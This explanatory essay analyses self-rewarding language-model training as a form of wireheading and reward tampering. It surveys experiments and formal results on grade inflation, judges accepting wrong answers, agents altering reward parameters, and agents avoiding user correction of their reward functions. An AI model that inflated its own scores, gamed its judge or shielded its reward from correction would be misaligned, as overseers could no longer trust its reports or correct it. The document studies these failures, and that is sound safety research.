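# Self-Reward as an Analogue of Wireheading and Reward Tampering

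## What self-reward, wireheading and reward tampering mean

Self-reward is a method of training language models in which the model supplies the reward for its own outputs. Suppose a model summarises a news article and gives its summary 10 out of 10, and training then uses that 10 as the reward. If the summary is good, training reinforces it without a human having to grade it. If the summary is poor, training still reinforces it, and perhaps also the habit of awarding tens. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) begins with a similar example, in which a summariser can raise its reward by writing better summaries or by reporting higher scores.

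The second route resembles wireheading, a long-standing concern that agents with access to their own reward signal will manipulate it and neglect the task. How similar the two are depends on how the training works.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Given a prompt, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the model that produces the answers or actions is called the policy. A judge gives each answer a score, called the reward. The judge may be a person, a program that checks arithmetic, a second network, or the policy itself under a different prompt. A training update then changes the weights slightly to make high-scoring answers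 more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

Whether an answer counts as "well-scored" usually depends on how other answers scored. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one common method in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and the update compares each score with the group's average. If four summaries score 10, 7, 7 and 4, the average is 7, so the update makes the first summary more likely and the last one less likely, while the middle two have almost no effect. A summary's actual quality affects the update only if the judge's score reflects it.

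The intended reward is what the designers want to measure, here the quality of the summary. The implemented reward is the number the training process uses, here the 10. Grade inflation is the amount by which a model's average grade for its own work exceeds its measured performance.

### Three forms of self-reward

In the most literal form of self-reward, a model writes a verdict on its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a version of Meta's Llama 2 write four candidate answers to each prompt. The same model graded each answer out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It graded every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Training then raised the probability of the highest-scoring answer relative to the lowest-scoring one. The first model's grades trained a second model,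 whose grades trained a third. This is a live judge, meaning one that changes along with the policy, whereas a frozen judge is a fixed earlier copy that keeps applying the old standard as the policy changes.

A model can also be rewarded for its confidence, without any written verdict. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists five variants of this reward, all computed from the probabilities inside the network. One averages the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to each token it wrote. A token with probability 0.9 contributes about −0.1 and a token with probability 0.3 about −1.2, so an answer the model was sure of at every step scores close to the maximum of zero. Another variant, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a flat distribution, in which every token is equally likely. Since a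 model can be confident in a wrong answer, these rewards are not always informative. Yang and colleagues give two conditions under which they are. The model must already give good solutions a useful share of probability, and its confidence must rise and fall with correctness on the tasks in question.

The remaining form is agreement among the model's own answers. The model answers the same maths problem many times, and the most common final answer is treated as correct because there is no answer key. Each attempt that reached that answer gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. If five out of eight attempts end in 42, those five get the reward even if 42 is wrong.

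In all three forms, the reward depends on the weights that training adjusts. This is most obvious when the reward is the model's confidence, which can rise because its probabilities become more concentrated, even if its usual answers stay the same.

Developers accept this because human evaluators are slow and expensive. Mathematics and code partly avoid the problem because a program can compare an answer with a key or run the code against tests, but essays and advice have no answer key. Yang and colleagues note that human evaluation gets more expensive as a model's reasoning gets longer and its tasks take more steps, and that on tasks near the limit of what experts can do, the evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find errors. Yuan and colleagues worry less about cost than about how good the judge can get. A judge trained on human preferences may be limited by human performance,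 and if it is also frozen, it cannot improve while the policy does.

Self-reward still relies on some human data. Yuan and colleagues first trained their model on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading, selected because their grades put answers in the same order as human rankings. They hoped the model could then improve beyond the standard set by the people who supplied the data.

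### From the rat's pedal to the delusion box

The word "wireheading" goes back to a laboratory accident. In 1953 the psychologist James Olds was studying a region of the rat brain involved in sleep at McGill University, and one electrode missed it. According to Olds's own account, reprinted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current. Olds then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends. It learned to run halfway down the right arm, where the current came on, and stopped there every time without going on to the food. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) was the first formal report.

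Later the rats operated the current themselves. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes a box with a pedal that delivered only the current. With the electrode in the most effective place, rats pressed as often as 7,000 times an hour. Olds's figures are more mixed than the account in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), in which the rats forgot to eat and sleep. Even in these original experiments, the degree of wireheading depended on where the electrode was. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept, then went back to the pedal. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down a good deal when they had the pedal all day. One of them made 1,000 presses in a daily one-hour session, but only 1,000 in a full 24 hours.

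Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes an early case in a program that did not use neural networks. The program, also called EURISKO, invented concepts and rules of thumb and gave each a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000. One of its first rules, H59, soon climbed to 999. Lenat could not see why at first, but then found that whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually fixed the problem with a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. A self-rewarding model with a live judge has no such protected level, because the judge shares its weights with the rest of the model.

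*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) presents a theoretical version using an imagined device called the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and passes everything through unchanged until the agent reprograms it. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as one of its inputs, so once it is confident enough that the box exists, it programs the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs also end up using the box. Only an agent built to seek knowledge avoids constant use of it, because it learns little about the outside world from inputs it has faked. The argument is mathematical and concerns idealised agents with unlimited computing power.

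The rat and the idealised agent reach the same behaviour in different ways. The agent works out in advance that the box will yield reward. The rat came upon the current by chance, and the current strengthened whatever the rat had just been doing. Self-reward training is closer to the rat's case, because a high grade strengthens whatever produced it. The network does not have to predict the grade or represent it as worth having.

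### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking is the broad term for gaining implemented reward without the intended result. It doesn't require interfering with the scoring, as another episode from EURISKO shows. Lenat had the program design fleets for a wargame about futuristic ships. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard and did no harm. EURISKO left the rules unchanged and exploited the fact that they described a battle poorly.

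Reward tampering occurs when an agent influences the process that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between altering the reward function itself and altering the information it receives about the world. In their example of the first, an agent that gets wireless software updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which installs a reward function that always returns the maximum reward. They also count interfering with the feedback that trains a reward function as tampering. This matters for self-reward because a live judge is a reward function that is still being trained.

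An agent wireheads when it controls its own reward signal instead of doing what the designers meant the signal to reward. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, which gives itself a constant reward of 1, is a pure example. An agent that slightly alters its scores and keeps doing the task is tampering with its reward but not wireheading.

Other authors define these terms differently. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking in which the agent tampers with the channel through which it observes its reward. Everitt and colleagues use the word for tampering with the reward program or its output, and they classify the delusion box separately as tampering with inputs. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, starts from direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre and extends the idea to the integrity of a machine's reward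 function. The same case can fall into different categories under different definitions. Africa and Ting's example of ordinary reward hacking is a robot gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped it. By Everitt and colleagues' definitions, this looks more like input tampering, since the gripper's position changed the input to the scoring process.

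The choice of label matters mainly because it affects which fix to try. Africa and Ting argue that reward hacking should be fixed by specifying the task better, and wireheading by designing the system so that the agent cannot control its reward at all.

A self-awarded 10 is hard to classify. The developers connected the grade to the reward on purpose, much as Olds connected the pedal to the electrode, and nobody broke into anything. The fault, if there is one, is that the grade no longer tracks the quality of the work. Everitt and colleagues' definition can cover this case, because they count an agent as tampering when its influence breaks the conditions under which the implemented reward would match the intended one. A weak summary that happens to use wording the judge scores highly is harder to classify. It affects the grade only through the judge's input text and leaves the judge's weights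 unchanged, so it could count as input tampering or as plain hacking.

### The analogy as a claim

The comparison between self-reward and wireheading comes down to three statements, and it needs all of them:

1. What the judge judges can influence the judge.
2. Training favours that influence.
3. The result is a worse judge or worse work.

The first statement could hold in two ways. The text of an answer can sway the judge's verdict, even if the judge is frozen. An update meant for the policy can also change the judge, because both roles share the same weights. Freezing the judge prevents only the second, while grading against a correct answer key prevents both.

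The second statement requires more than opportunity, and methods called "self-reward" differ considerably on this point. In Africa and Ting's set-up, the model produces both an answer and a grade, and the update covers both, so training directly reinforces giving high grades. Yuan and colleagues' method uses the grades to decide which answer wins but updates the model only on the answers, so the judge can become more lenient only as a side effect.

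The third statement needs evidence from outside the loop, such as human ratings or an answer key, because the model's own grades cannot settle it. A judge that changes during training might get better, as Yuan and colleagues hoped, but it might also get worse. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) put a Gemma model in both roles, and in three of five runs the judge passed more answers while accuracy did not measurably change. A judge can also become lenient without the answers getting worse, or the answers can drift towards errors it misses while its standards stay the same.

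The three statements don't require the model to want a high grade, and they leave open what self-reward produces inside the network. One candidate is an internal evaluator, a part of the network that represents how good an output is and causally affects what the model produces. A summariser with an internal evaluator would avoid a bad sentence because of that representation, and a researcher who altered the representation would change the summariser's writing. The model would write to the evaluator's standard whether the evaluator was accurate or badly corrupted.

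The alternative to an evaluator is a self-reinforcing disposition, a tendency that grows because it produces its own reward, without the model representing any standard. Suppose the summariser starts with a slight tendency to write long, assured summaries and a slight tendency to grade such summaries highly. Each update strengthens the first tendency and possibly the second. After enough updates, the model writes at length and gives itself tens, though it has no internal representation of quality. He et al. find that confidence and agreement rewards amplify preferences the model already had, a process they call sharpening. This fits a disposition better than an evaluator. Written verdicts are more likely to produce an evaluator, if anything does, because they make the model apply stated criteria to a finished answer.

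## Formal models of an agent that can influence its own reward

Formal work on wireheading mostly leaves training aside. Researchers assume an agent that already chooses its actions to collect as much reward as it can, then work out when interfering with the reward would be its best choice. This assumption lets them prove results about tampering, including when an agent would have no reason to do it. But the assumption may not fit self-rewarded language models, because rewards can shape a network during training even if the network never plans to obtain them.

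### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it tries to maximise, and round nodes are everything else, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means one node can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

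The diagrams are used to find instrumental goals, which are events an agent has reason to cause because they raise its reward. An event can be an instrumental goal only if an unbroken chain of arrows runs from a decision, through the event, to a reward. If a judge reads and grades a summary, one chain runs from the agent's decision through the summary's accuracy to the grade, and another runs through its confident wording. If a program grades the summary on length alone, no chain runs through accuracy, so the agent has no reason to be accurate.

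If a diagram has no chain of arrows from an event to the reward, the reward cannot depend on that event, but a chain shows only that it could. For example, the diagram looks the same whether or not a judge that reads confident wording gives it any weight. Everitt and colleagues therefore hold that a diagram can show the absence of an instrumental goal but never its presence, and they conclude only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. An experiment is needed to find out whether training exploits an arrow from a model's answers to its own grades.

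### Rocks, diamonds and two kinds of tampering

Most reinforcement learning problems have a fixed reward function, but Everitt and colleagues let it change. They write the reward at time t as R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ (theta) is the setting of the reward function at that moment. If the agent's actions can affect Θ, their causal diagram has a path from action to reward function to reward, through which the agent can tamper with the function. The agent can also tamper with the function's input, which is an observation of the world such as a camera image, by changing how that observation relates to the world.

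In the running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The implemented reward multiplies each count by a parameter that can be +1 or −1. Both parameters start with the wrong sign, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. One tile represents the user, who sets both parameters correctly when the agent walks over it. Two more tiles hold the parameters, and the agent flips a parameter by standing on its tile.

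The designers rely on the agent to pass the user and stay off the parameter tiles. But an agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0. Within the grid itself, changing the parameters is simply a good move, and it counts as tampering only because the designers regard those tiles as a reward function that the agent should leave alone.

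In another version of the grid, the reward function counts diamonds in the goal area, but its only input is the agent's camera view, which covers four tiles. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the lens. It gets the most reward by adding four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

If an agent and its reward function rely on the same camera, an agent that fakes the camera's input also loses its own view of the world. Everitt and colleagues note that this drawback disappears when the reward function has its own input, which makes the incentive to tamper stronger. A judge that reads a finished summary has its own input in this sense, so the policy can mislead it without losing any information about the article.

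One proposed remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that taped a picture of a diamond to its own lens could still believe there was no diamond behind it, so it would get no reward for the picture. This works only if the beliefs track the world and the reward function interprets them correctly. Rewarding a model's confidence is a little like this remedy, since that reward also comes from inside the network. But the proof concerns an agent with no reason to alter its own beliefs, whereas training on confidence directly changes the probabilities used to compute the reward.

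### When the agent chooses its own grade

Africa and Ting model self-reward more directly. In their self-grading model, an action is a pair (y, g), where y is the answer and g is the grade between 0 and 1 that the agent gives it. The implemented reward is g. The intended reward is the true quality of y, which is not used to calculate the implemented reward.

They analyse it with a lemma about a wider class of problems, in which an agent acts over many steps and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ (gamma), so a reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much. The lemma rests on three assumptions:

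1. Some manipulating action brings an expected reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
2. Task actions, which affect the reward only by changing the world, bring an expected reward of at most r, and r is less than 1.
3. The manipulating action is available in every state.

Under these assumptions manipulation beats every task action in every state. The proof is short. An agent that always manipulates collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because no single reward exceeds 1. Now let the agent take one task action and then behave as well as possible. It gets at most r immediately and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is at least

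1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r,

which is greater than zero.

With γ = 0.9 and task rewards of at most 0.8, an agent that always manipulates its reward gets a discounted return of 10. An agent that takes one task action and then always manipulates gets at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8, and one that only ever does the task gets at most 8.

The guaranteed gap of 0.2 between manipulating now and doing the task once is the same for every value of γ, so even an agent with γ = 0, which cares only about its next reward, does better by manipulating. *MONA* (2025) uses causal diagrams to reach a similar result for agents that optimise one step at a time. These agents have no incentive to control later states and rewards, but they keep their incentive to control current ones, including any grade they award themselves.

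Self-grading fits the assumption that a manipulating action is always available, because the model can give any answer a grade of 1 and earn a reward of 1. The assumption that honest rewards stay below the manipulated reward is less secure. If a model always gets single-digit sums right, its honest grade is already 1, so manipulation earns no more than honesty. Africa and Ting assume imperfect performance, which is more plausible for summaries than for easy arithmetic.

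The lemma predicts that a model will inflate its grades, but not that it will abandon its task. A good summary graded 1 and a page of nonsense graded 1 both earn exactly 1, as does every other answer with the top grade. There is therefore a manipulating action for each thing the model could write, and the lemma gives no reason to prefer one over another. In one of Africa and Ting's experiments, a model kept getting 75% of its sums right while it inflated its grades.

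The lemma implies that once every answer earns 1, the reward no longer favors good answers over bad ones. If good answers had some disadvantage for the agent, such as taking longer, even a slight one would favor nonsense. The self-grading model includes no such disadvantage, so it doesn't determine what happens to quality.

### Judging the future by today's standards

An agent that can change its reward function might still have no incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the agent evaluate possible futures with its current reward function. A standard agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ), scoring each future state with the reward function in place at that time. The modified agent at time k adds up R(Sₜ;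 Θₖ), scoring every future state with the reward function it has at time k. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation.

Suppose a summariser considers changing its judge to give every summary a ten, then writing whatever is quickest. A standard agent makes the change because it expects tens from the new judge. An agent that evaluates the plan with its current judge predicts that the summaries will be hasty, scores them as threes, and rejects the plan.

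In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe a chess agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function (its measure of how well things are going) with one that always returns 1. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how a modification would change its later behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function.

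But anticipation gives the agent a reason to protect its judge. The agent knows that its later actions will follow its later judge. If someone replaces the judge, those actions will serve the replacement, and the present judge would rate the outcome poorly. Everitt and colleagues show that preserving the reward function is then the only instrumental goal the agent can have towards it, given three conditions:

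- The function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It gives the agent no information about how the world will change.
- It scores states of the world, regardless of which reward function is in force at the time.

On the grid, this agent leaves the parameter tiles alone but also avoids the user, because its current reward function rewards rocks and the user would change that. The agent then collects rocks. The designers had counted on it to pass the user, so by Everitt and colleagues' definition it has tampered with its reward function by keeping it the same. Because the agent protects its initial reward function, any errors in that function go uncorrected.

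A variant of this agent plans as if its current judge will guide all its later actions, even though a different judge may take over. Because its plans ignore changes to the judge, it has no reason to cause or prevent them. On the grid, it doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, so it gets the corrected reward function and collects diamonds.

The choice between these agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the judge from accidents or to let users correct it. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues treated failure to anticipate self-modification as a fault, and it can be one. An agent that is indifferent to changes in its judge will accept a correction, but it also will not try to avoid a harmful change.

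These differences in how an agent treats its judge can arise from details of the training method, even if neither the agent nor its designers reasoned about judges. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, and some versions seem to produce agents that take future changes into account. Q-learning learns from the best next action available, whether or not the agent takes it, and seems to produce agents that ignore future changes.

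### Learning a reward without steering it

An agent could also plan for the fact that its judge is still learning, and might then steer what the judge learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) sets out the conditions a learning process must meet to prevent this.

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and then adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what the parents would say.

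Suppose the parents always agree, but the child does not know on which career. The right career is then a fact about the world, and asking either parent reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be some way of assigning reward functions to environments such that, for every history h of actions and observations,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

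where R is a reward function and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's history can tell it which environment it is in, but it cannot change which reward function goes with that environment.

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Choosing whom to ask then amounts to choosing a reward function. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable, because the agent's expected reward function depends on how it acts. An agent may even give up reward to rig the process. If asking the mother subtracts 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father, even though asking her is the worse choice under either reward function.

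An agent may still manipulate its reward function even if it cannot change what that function will be on average. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and that normally earns its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it earns it if its own side loses. Either way, the chance of ending up with a reward for white winning is one half, so reversing the reward does not change the average. The agent reverses it anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

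An agent can also avoid learning its reward function. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a grid where walking to a parent counts as asking whether to be a banker or a doctor. In one run, both parents would have said "doctor", but an agent that asked neither scored itself by an equal mix of the banker and doctor reward functions. The trained agent therefore avoided both parents and went straight for the banker's money, which earned 4.9 under the mix but −0.1 under the doctor reward function it would have learned from either parent. Going for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9 under the doctor reward function.

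The same risks apply to a live judge, since the policy's own answers help to form it. A thought experiment from Armstrong and colleagues helps show what freezing the judge achieves. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent cannot change that reward. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. A live judge is more like the second case, and freezing it makes it like the first.

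Armstrong and colleagues also consider a third instruction, to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but this doesn't change what would have been there otherwise. The equivalent for self-reward would be a judge that keeps learning as though the policy's answers had never affected it, which is hard to arrange when the judge and the policy share weights. An uninfluenceable process is also harder to correct later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle much of it in advance.

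### The reward and what it stands for

These remedies assume that the designers can tell the agent what its reward is meant to measure. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent learning its goal from rewards can never determine this from evidence.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera sees. To test them, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper,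 so it rejects the hypothesis about the box and tries to control what the camera sees.

An experiment can break the link between the reward and the state of the world, but not between the reward and itself, so it can only count against the explanation that the state of the world pleased the designers. However carefully they choose their rewards, the agent can always conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them.

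An obvious reply is that the operators could cover the box themselves now and then, and press a button to tell the agent that the resulting reward doesn't count. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen answered that the agent could keep the camera theory by adding an exception, so that the reward is what the camera sees except when someone presses the button. Enough exceptions might make the theory too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and Cohen thought this worth investigating.

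The argument also assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would, and that it plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognizing the value of an experiment. The agent must not begin with a strong bias towards the box theory, and the experiment must require little sacrifice. Cohen thinks a chess program would probably escape the problem. "I get reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler theory than one that involves a planet, a computer and a circuit that records wins, so the program would have no reason to test the complicated one.

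Self-grading easily meets the last two of these assumptions. The model could theorize that its reward depends on the quality of the summary or that it depends on the grade, and every honest grade fits both theories. Forming the theory about the grade requires no knowledge of cameras or computers. The model can easily test which theory is right by writing a bad summary and giving it a ten. It is much less clear whether a language model forms such theories about its reward, or would run the test if it did.

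### One network in two roles

The arguments based on missing causal arrows carry over best to a network that grades itself. If the judge is frozen, the policy's answers have no causal path to the judge's later standards, so no answer can earn reward by changing them. An answer's wording can still influence the judge's verdict.

The dominance lemma applies more directly to some self-reward setups than to others, because it depends on what counts as an action. In Africa and Ting's setup, the action includes the grade, so the model can manipulate its reward just by writing the highest grade. Yuan and colleagues update the model only on its answers, so a manipulating action would have to be a kind of answer that gets the highest grade for any prompt. Such an answer might exist, but the model would have to find it.

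Even where the lemma applies, it describes the best policy, not how training proceeds. If a model never gave itself a ten during training, the update would have no ten to reinforce, no matter how much reward a ten would have brought.

A planning agent might make its judge more lenient now in order to get better grades later. But if training credits each answer only with its own grade, an answer that makes the judge more lenient in later rounds gets no credit for the higher grades that other answers then receive. The one-step agents in *MONA* are a similar case. Training of this kind directly favours inflating the current grade, but not corrupting the future judge.

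Even when the diagrams show that an agent has no incentive to change the judge, the judge may still be corrupted. The diagrams trace only how the agent's actions can affect its reward. When the policy and the judge share weights, an update to the policy could make the judge more lenient or stricter even though no answer earned reward by changing the judge.

The proof that an agent using its current judge would only protect that judge, or would leave it alone, also does not apply when the judge and the policy are the same network. The proof requires a private reward function, one that affects the world only through the actions the agent chooses. With shared weights, a change to the judge can change the answers directly.

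The largest gap concerns the agent. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that their diagrams describe an agent that "knows" the framework it is in. They call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", since a network trained in advance may run with fixed weights and receive no reward. They consider the fiction justified if it predicts what the system does. Whether it does so for self-rewarded language models depends on whether those models plan for reward, which cannot be determined from a diagram.

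Inflated scores can do lasting damage even without a planner. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose weights never change. After each task, the agent stores its answer in a memory with a score that it or a related model assigned. When a similar task comes up, it retrieves old answers to use as examples. Wrong answers with inflated scores therefore influence later answers, which the agent also stores.

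Suppose the memory holds nine correct answers and one wrong one, and the agent retrieves each with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. With honest scores of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, the agent retrieves the wrong answer about 4% of the time. If the wrong answer also has a score of 1, this rises to 10%. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that inflated scores can do harm even if retrieval ignores them, as long as the agent trusts a retrieved answer more when its score is higher.

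The damage in their main experiment was moderate. On a benchmark of database queries, an agent with self-graded memory got 54.0% right, compared with 52.4% for the same agent without a memory. Correcting the inflated scores, without access to the right answers, raised the result to 56.9%. Inflation had therefore eliminated more than half of the improvement that the corrected memory gave.

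## How training could change the judge when both roles share weights

An update that raises a self-rewarding model's average grade could change its answers, its grading or both. Which of these the update directly optimizes depends on whether its calculation treats a grade as a fixed number or as an output of the weights.

### The two terms of the gradient

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y, and let s(y) be the judge's average score for that answer. Training tries to raise the expected score,

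J = Σ p(y) s(y),

where the sum runs over every possible answer. In self-reward, both p and s depend on the weights.

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. By the product rule,

∇J = Σ s(y) ∇p(y) + Σ p(y) ∇s(y).

Nobody can list every possible answer, so training estimates these sums from a sample of answers that the policy has written. Since ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y), both sums become averages over such answers:

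∇J = E[s(y) ∇log p(y)] + E[∇s(y)].

The answer term, E[s(y) ∇log p(y)], makes well-scored answers more likely, while the judge term, E[∇s(y)], makes the judge score the same answers higher. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general formula for cases like this, where the same parameters affect both what is sampled and how it is scored.

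Standard policy-gradient methods, the usual way of training language models on rewards, drop the judge term. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual derivation assumes the reward does not depend on the policy's weights, which makes ∇s(y) zero. This assumption holds when a person or a separate program gives the score, but not in self-reward. The software can still use the standard formula by running the judge, recording a 7, and multiplying the answer's gradient by 7, without tracing how the weights produced the 7. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula this way, rewarding agreement with the model's majority answer.

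An update of this kind does not directly push the judge towards leniency, even though a more lenient judge would raise the score. If the method also compares each score with the group's average, adding a point to every grade does not change the update. But the score can still rise without better work, and some training setups bring the judge term back.

### Reinforcing or differentiating the grade

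The model samples its written grade just as it samples its answer, so when it writes "8", it had some probability of writing "6". The grade also serves as the reward. If the training update covers the grade's tokens as well as the answer's, it therefore makes high grades more likely.

This is the judge term again. Let q(g) be the probability that the model gives answer y the grade g. Then s(y) is the average of g, and the same steps as before give

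∇s(y) = E[g ∇log q(g)].

Under Schulman and colleagues' general rule, every sampled quantity that depends directly on the weights contributes its own log-probability term, multiplied by whatever it affects downstream. So an update that includes the grade's term contains, on average, the whole judge term, even though the software still treats each reward as a plain number. Africa and Ting train this way, combining the log-probabilities of the answer and the grade in one update.

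Suppose the model writes the same mediocre summary twice and grades it 5 once and 10 once. The average is 7.5, so the update reinforces the attempt graded 10 with a weight of +2.5 and discourages the attempt graded 5 with a weight of −2.5. Because the summaries are identical, their contributions cancel, leaving only a push towards writing 10 and away from writing 5. By the dominance lemma, the top grade is the best choice here, and an update like this could lead the model to it without any planning. Yuan and colleagues avoid this effect by updating only on the answers, not the grades.

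Developers could also differentiate the score directly. They can multiply each possible grade by its probability and add up the results, rather than sampling one grade. This gives a predicted grade that varies smoothly with the weights. Zhang and colleagues do this to train better judges. Their reward is highest when the predicted grade equals a known correct grade, so the judge term moves the prediction towards the correct value. If the reward were the predicted grade itself, the same term would push every grade towards the maximum. Developers could also differentiate confidence rewards, which are smooth functions of the weights.

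### Blind spots and side effects

Even without the judge term, answers can drift towards mistakes that the judge misses. The answer term reinforces whatever scores well, and a wrong answer that the judge accepts scores as well as a right one.

Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* with judges that were frozen and separate from the policy. The policies were small Qwen models solving school maths problems, and the judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. Under a judge with 3 billion weights, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A larger judge accepted a solution that had the correct number of pictures drawn by each of three people (5, 8 and 28) but gave their total as 31 instead of 41.

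Wang also ran the same training with correctness as the reward. The larger policy then gained about 5 percentage points of accuracy, so it failed to improve under the judges because of their rewards. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even when rewarded for correctness, so the short training recipe could explain why it didn't improve under the judges. The falls in accuracy are harder to explain that way, since the smaller policy's accuracy stayed about the same when the recipe rewarded correctness.

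Selecting among finished answers can have a similar effect without any training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model with fixed weights wrote 16 programs for each coding problem and judged them itself. For a single program, the acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. When the model picked the program it judged best of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, although the chosen programs passed their tests about as often as single programs did.

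Shared weights add another possibility, which is that an update made for answering changes how the model judges. If an update moves the weights by a small step Δ, the judge's score for any fixed answer z changes by about

∇s(z) · Δ.

This product can be positive, which raises the score, or negative, which lowers it, and standard training does nothing to control which.

The direction of training's side effect on the judge is easier to predict with confidence rewards than with written verdicts, which have no built-in link to an answer's probability. If an answer's score is its own log-probability, making that answer likelier also raises its score.

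There is little evidence about which way this side effect usually shifts written verdicts. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce solutions did not improve its ability to check them, although training it to check solutions did improve the solutions it produced. This is evidence against the idea that a model automatically becomes a better judge as it becomes a better writer, but it does not show that the judge becomes lenient.

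*RecurSE* (2026) describes a run in which the checker was updated along with the policy. The checker improved sharply around the best checkpoint, then became less accurate as training continued. The policy's task in that run was grading, so the run is weaker evidence about how a judge changes when a model trains on essays or arithmetic.

### Choosing a model by its own score

Developers usually save several checkpoints (copies of the model) during training and keep one. They may also try several training settings and keep the best result. If they choose by highest self-score, they can select the most lenient judge, even if no training update pushed the model towards leniency.

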